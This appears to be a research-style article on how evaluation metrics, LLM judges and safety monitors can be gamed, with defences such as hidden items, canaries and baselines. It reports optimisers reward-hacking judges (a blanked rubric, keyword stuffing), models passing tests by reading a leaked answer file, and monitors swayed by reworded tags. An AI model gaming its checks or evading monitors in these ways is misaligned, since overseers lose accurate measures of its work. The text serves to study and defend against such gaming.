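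One extreme item can have an even larger effect on a Pearson correlation. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) traces this problem to earlier work on translation. Suppose people score four systems 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a judge scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2. The Pearson correlation and tau-b are both 0. Adding a fifth system that the people and the judge both score −10 raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99 and tau-b to 0.5.

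The best defence is to report results on the severe items separately, since recall in the table doesn't change. This doesn't help if the evaluator also chooses severe items that are easy to recognise.

### Submitting the luckiest version

A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can report a higher score through luck alone. Suppose 27 judge models each order 80% of pairs correctly in the long run, and each is tested on 200 independent pairs. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, so the best of the 27 will score about 86% on average.

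Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. They estimate that choosing the best of ten versions can add about 100 points to a rating, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%.

Developers can also train on data from the test's source. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of this gain may be a real improvement at answering the questions people ask. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

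"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score, ban retractions, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. These rules would stop selective reporting on the site, but a developer can still build a similar test in-house and submit only the version that scores best.

### Making hard cases disappear

One can also game these scores by creating ties. Deutsch and colleagues showed that sorting a metric's scores into buckets can tie every item in a difficult group. Tau-b is then undefined for that group, so the group drops out of the average.

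A developer can raise a judge's average tau-b by rounding its scores if the evaluator drops prompts where tau-b is undefined. Suppose a judge scores three answers to each of two prompts, and people rank the answers first, second and third. On the easy prompt, the judge gives them 9.1, 5.2 and 2.3, so tau-b is 1. On the hard prompt, it gives them 7.2, 7.1 and 7.3, which puts one pair in the right order and two in the wrong order, so tau-b is −0.33. The average is 0.33. If the developer rounds the scores to whole numbers, all three answers to the hard prompt get a 7, so its tau-b is undefined. An evaluator who drops that prompt then reports an average of 1.

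Counting an undefined result as 0, as Dilanni and Deutsch do with their own measure, lowers the average to 0.5. That is still above 0.33, so rounding still raises the average wherever a judge does worse than chance. Accuracy with ties would fall from 67% to 50% here, because people tied none of these pairs, but the same rounding can raise it when human ties are common.

### Shortcuts in the data

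A model can also score well by using clues that have little to do with good judgment. To detect this, Perrella and colleagues built "sentinel" metrics. Each is trained to predict human scores for translations, but its input is only the original text, only the translation, or only a reference translation.

Dilanni and Deutsch included the sentinels in a comparison of 26 metrics for English–German translation. The table gives each metric's score and rank, with BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, for comparison.

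| Metric | Pearson correlation, all texts pooled | Accuracy with ties, within each text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, original text only | 0.262 (13th) | 0.429 (25th) |
| Sentinel, reference only | 0.246 (15th) | 0.429 (25th) |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.306 (10th) | 0.517 (6th) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22nd) | 0.431 (23rd) |
| Best metric | 0.459 (1st) | 0.542 (1st) |

The first sentinel scores translations without seeing them, yet it easily beats BLEU on pooled texts. It has probably learned that difficult texts get worse translations. Comparing only translations of the same text removes this shortcut, since the sentinel gives them all the same score. This comparison doesn't stop the translation-only sentinel, which Dilanni and Deutsch think mostly detects poor fluency and style. A judge of harmful answers could similarly score only the prompt, because dangerous questions tend to get more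 harmful answers.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for such clues in data on AI agents. In LinuxArena, a collection of agents' actions on computer systems, attacks had shorter commands than honest work, and average command length separated the two with an AUC of 0.91.

A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Among LinuxArena runs with roughly similar command lengths, one monitoring model had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for length. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested models directly by changing a clue without changing the agent's action. In one dataset, a tag marks text from untrusted sources. Rewording the tag lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate by 8.3 percentage points but didn't change GPT-5.6 Luna's.

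### Exaggerating the differences between models

A judge can agree with people better than they agree with each other and still give distorted scores. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts scored and ranked six language models' answers to 413 management questions. Two experts' rankings of the same answers had an average tau of 0.34, while a judge model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, reached 0.47 with individual experts. But the judge exaggerated the gap between the best and worst models. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave them average scores of 4.54 and 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

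Arnal and colleagues call the judge's higher correlation an artifact of this wider spread. Stretching the scores alone can't raise tau, because the order stays the same. But tau can rise if the gaps between models grow and the judge's scores don't vary more from question to question. The judge's ranking on each question then moves closer to the overall ranking, which is a good guess at any one expert's opinion.

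Based on the experts' average ranks, a fixed list that put the six models in the same order on every question, without reading any answers, would have an average Spearman's rho of 0.52 with an expert's ranking. That corresponds to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.4, which is higher than the tau between two experts and not far below the judge's.

These figures don't prove that DeepSeek used a shortcut. A judge that is less erratic than a single expert would also beat the agreement between experts. Arnal and colleagues also tested only one judge. Still, an evaluator should check that a judge clearly beats the fixed list before treating it as a substitute for an expert.

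### When training finds the trick

Training can exploit these weaknesses without anyone identifying them first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes how optimisation can exploit an evaluator's errors by changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs (as best-of-N does), or rewriting its instructions.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that used a language model to rewrite a judge's instructions, aiming to bring the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, the software filled each gap with a 3, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system promoted this version as the best so far. A rank coefficient would have exposed the failure, because identical ratings contain no ranking.

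In another example, a judge compared a model's explanations with human ones. The optimiser's instructions were to fill the explanations with keywords the judge rewarded, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the model was no better at finding defects. The size of this increase is uncertain because the two percentages must come from different numbers of cases. The tests that graded explanations had at most 19 cases, and a single test would need at least 65 to produce both percentages.

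An optimiser can also learn from a mistake in the human labels. In one case, a software bug had labelled a contract acceptable even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. To match that label, the optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the model's instructions, which raised the score but made the model worse.

Changing a model's weights can have similar effects. *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model for human-like conversation that did reasonably well in isolation but caused severe reward hacking in training. The language model learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. The reward model scored replies without their context, which probably made inconsistencies hard to detect.

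Wahi's defence is to let fixed rules overrule the judge. A program rejects a rewrite if, for example, the new instructions no longer produce output in the required format, and it reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 changes that such checks stopped, although one was the placeholder incident, which only a human review had caught. The rules work for errors a program can recognise, but Wahi has none for a judge that ranks harms in the wrong order, like one that treated a stray semicolon as more important than an illegal three-year contract term.

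### Gaming the remedies

Measures designed to catch severe errors can be gamed by blocking everything. A filter that does this has a critical-miss rate of zero and prevents all the harm. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, but it can still score well on other common measures, such as F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of blocked items that are unsafe). In AgentHarm-Traj, 72% of the 731 agent steps are unsafe, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculate that blocking every step gives an F1 of 0.836.

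A limit on false alarms stops a judge from catching every severe answer by flagging everything. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) set each judge's threshold so that it flagged 5% of acceptable answers in a validation set. The rate may be higher on other data, and even 5% can be too high. If one answer in 1,000 is severe, a 5% rate means about 50 false alarms for every severe answer.

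A model can score well on top-weighted measures by memorising the worst cases. Suppose a developer knows which ten of 1,000 test answers are severe and trains a model to put them first in the right order. The model ranks the other 990 at random. Its tau is 0.02 on average, but its RBO is 0.86 with p = 0.9, and its recall on severe items is 100%. The model would recognise a new severe answer no better than chance.

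An evaluator who can choose weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner. In the robot experiment, three of the four versions of the classifier came out best at some weight for false alarms. Evaluators have similar freedom in choosing how a coefficient groups its items. In the comparison by Dilanni and Deutsch, the metric metametrics_qe ranked 5th by a Pearson correlation over all translations together and 19th by the average of separate correlations for each text.

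Another choice is whether to weight steps or whole interactions equally. On the 731 agent steps, a safety model called TS-Guard had an F1 of 0.902. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave each interaction equal weight, F1 fell to 0.719, because the harmful interactions had more than four times as many steps as the harmless ones. The lower figure is more impressive, though, because blocking everything would have an F1 of 0.535 under the new weights, so TS-Guard's lead over that policy grows from 0.07 to 0.18.

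Publishing the items, the coefficient and the weights before testing any model stops an evaluator from choosing them to fit the results. But the weights may still be wrong, and developers will know exactly what to optimize for.

### Paired measures, hidden items and baselines

Reporting two measures that fail in different ways prevents the simplest tricks. Flagging everything ruins the false-alarm rate, and giving every item the same score leaves tau undefined. But a good shortcut improves both measures. For AgentDojo-Traj, another set of agent steps, Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a rule based only on the name of the tool the agent was using, and it had an F1 of 0.901 and a balanced accuracy of 0.925.

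Hidden severe items prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a shortcut that works on the published items can also work on them. The tool-name rule had an F1 of 0.901 on interactions it hadn't seen. This fell to 0.495 only when the researchers held back an entire domain, with mostly unfamiliar tools. Hidden items should therefore come from different sources than the published ones. They also lose value with use, because a developer who gets a score for each of 27 versions can pick one that scored well by luck.

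Tuning a judge without holding out any items to test it on can make it look much better than it is. Wahi tuned one on 15 code directories until it matched the reference scores on 80% of them, but it matched only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since people scored the 15 and a language model scored the rest.

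Small hidden sets provide only weak evidence, though. Wahi argues that one improvement is real because the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. The second gain amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could shift the result by one. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), tuning a judge on 20 samples raised its agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten others.

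Wahi also recommends canaries, which are test cases that a model should pass only by cheating. One contract test accidentally required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some models passed it, along with all 46 other cases, because they had found a file containing the answers. Without access to files, the pass rate was 68.1%. In a ranking test, a canary could be a pair that the evaluator deliberately ranked in the wrong order. One such pair is weak evidence, because a model that guesses matches it half the time, but guessing matches ten independent pairs only about once in 1,024 attempts. Canaries can reveal leaked labels, but they don't detect shortcuts or over-flagging.

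Baseline scores from trivial models show how much of a result requires no judgment. In the English–German comparison, giving all translations of a text the same score earned an accuracy of 0.429, so BLEU's 0.431 shows almost no judgment. Useful baselines for a harm ranking include a constant score, the length of the answer, a judge that sees only the prompt, and a fixed order of the models that wrote the answers. Baselines can't detect a shortcut that nobody thought to test, and a model that beats them may still rely on a shortcut. Comparing items that match on the suspected clue, as in the LinuxArena test with similar command lengths, gives better evidence of what the model adds.
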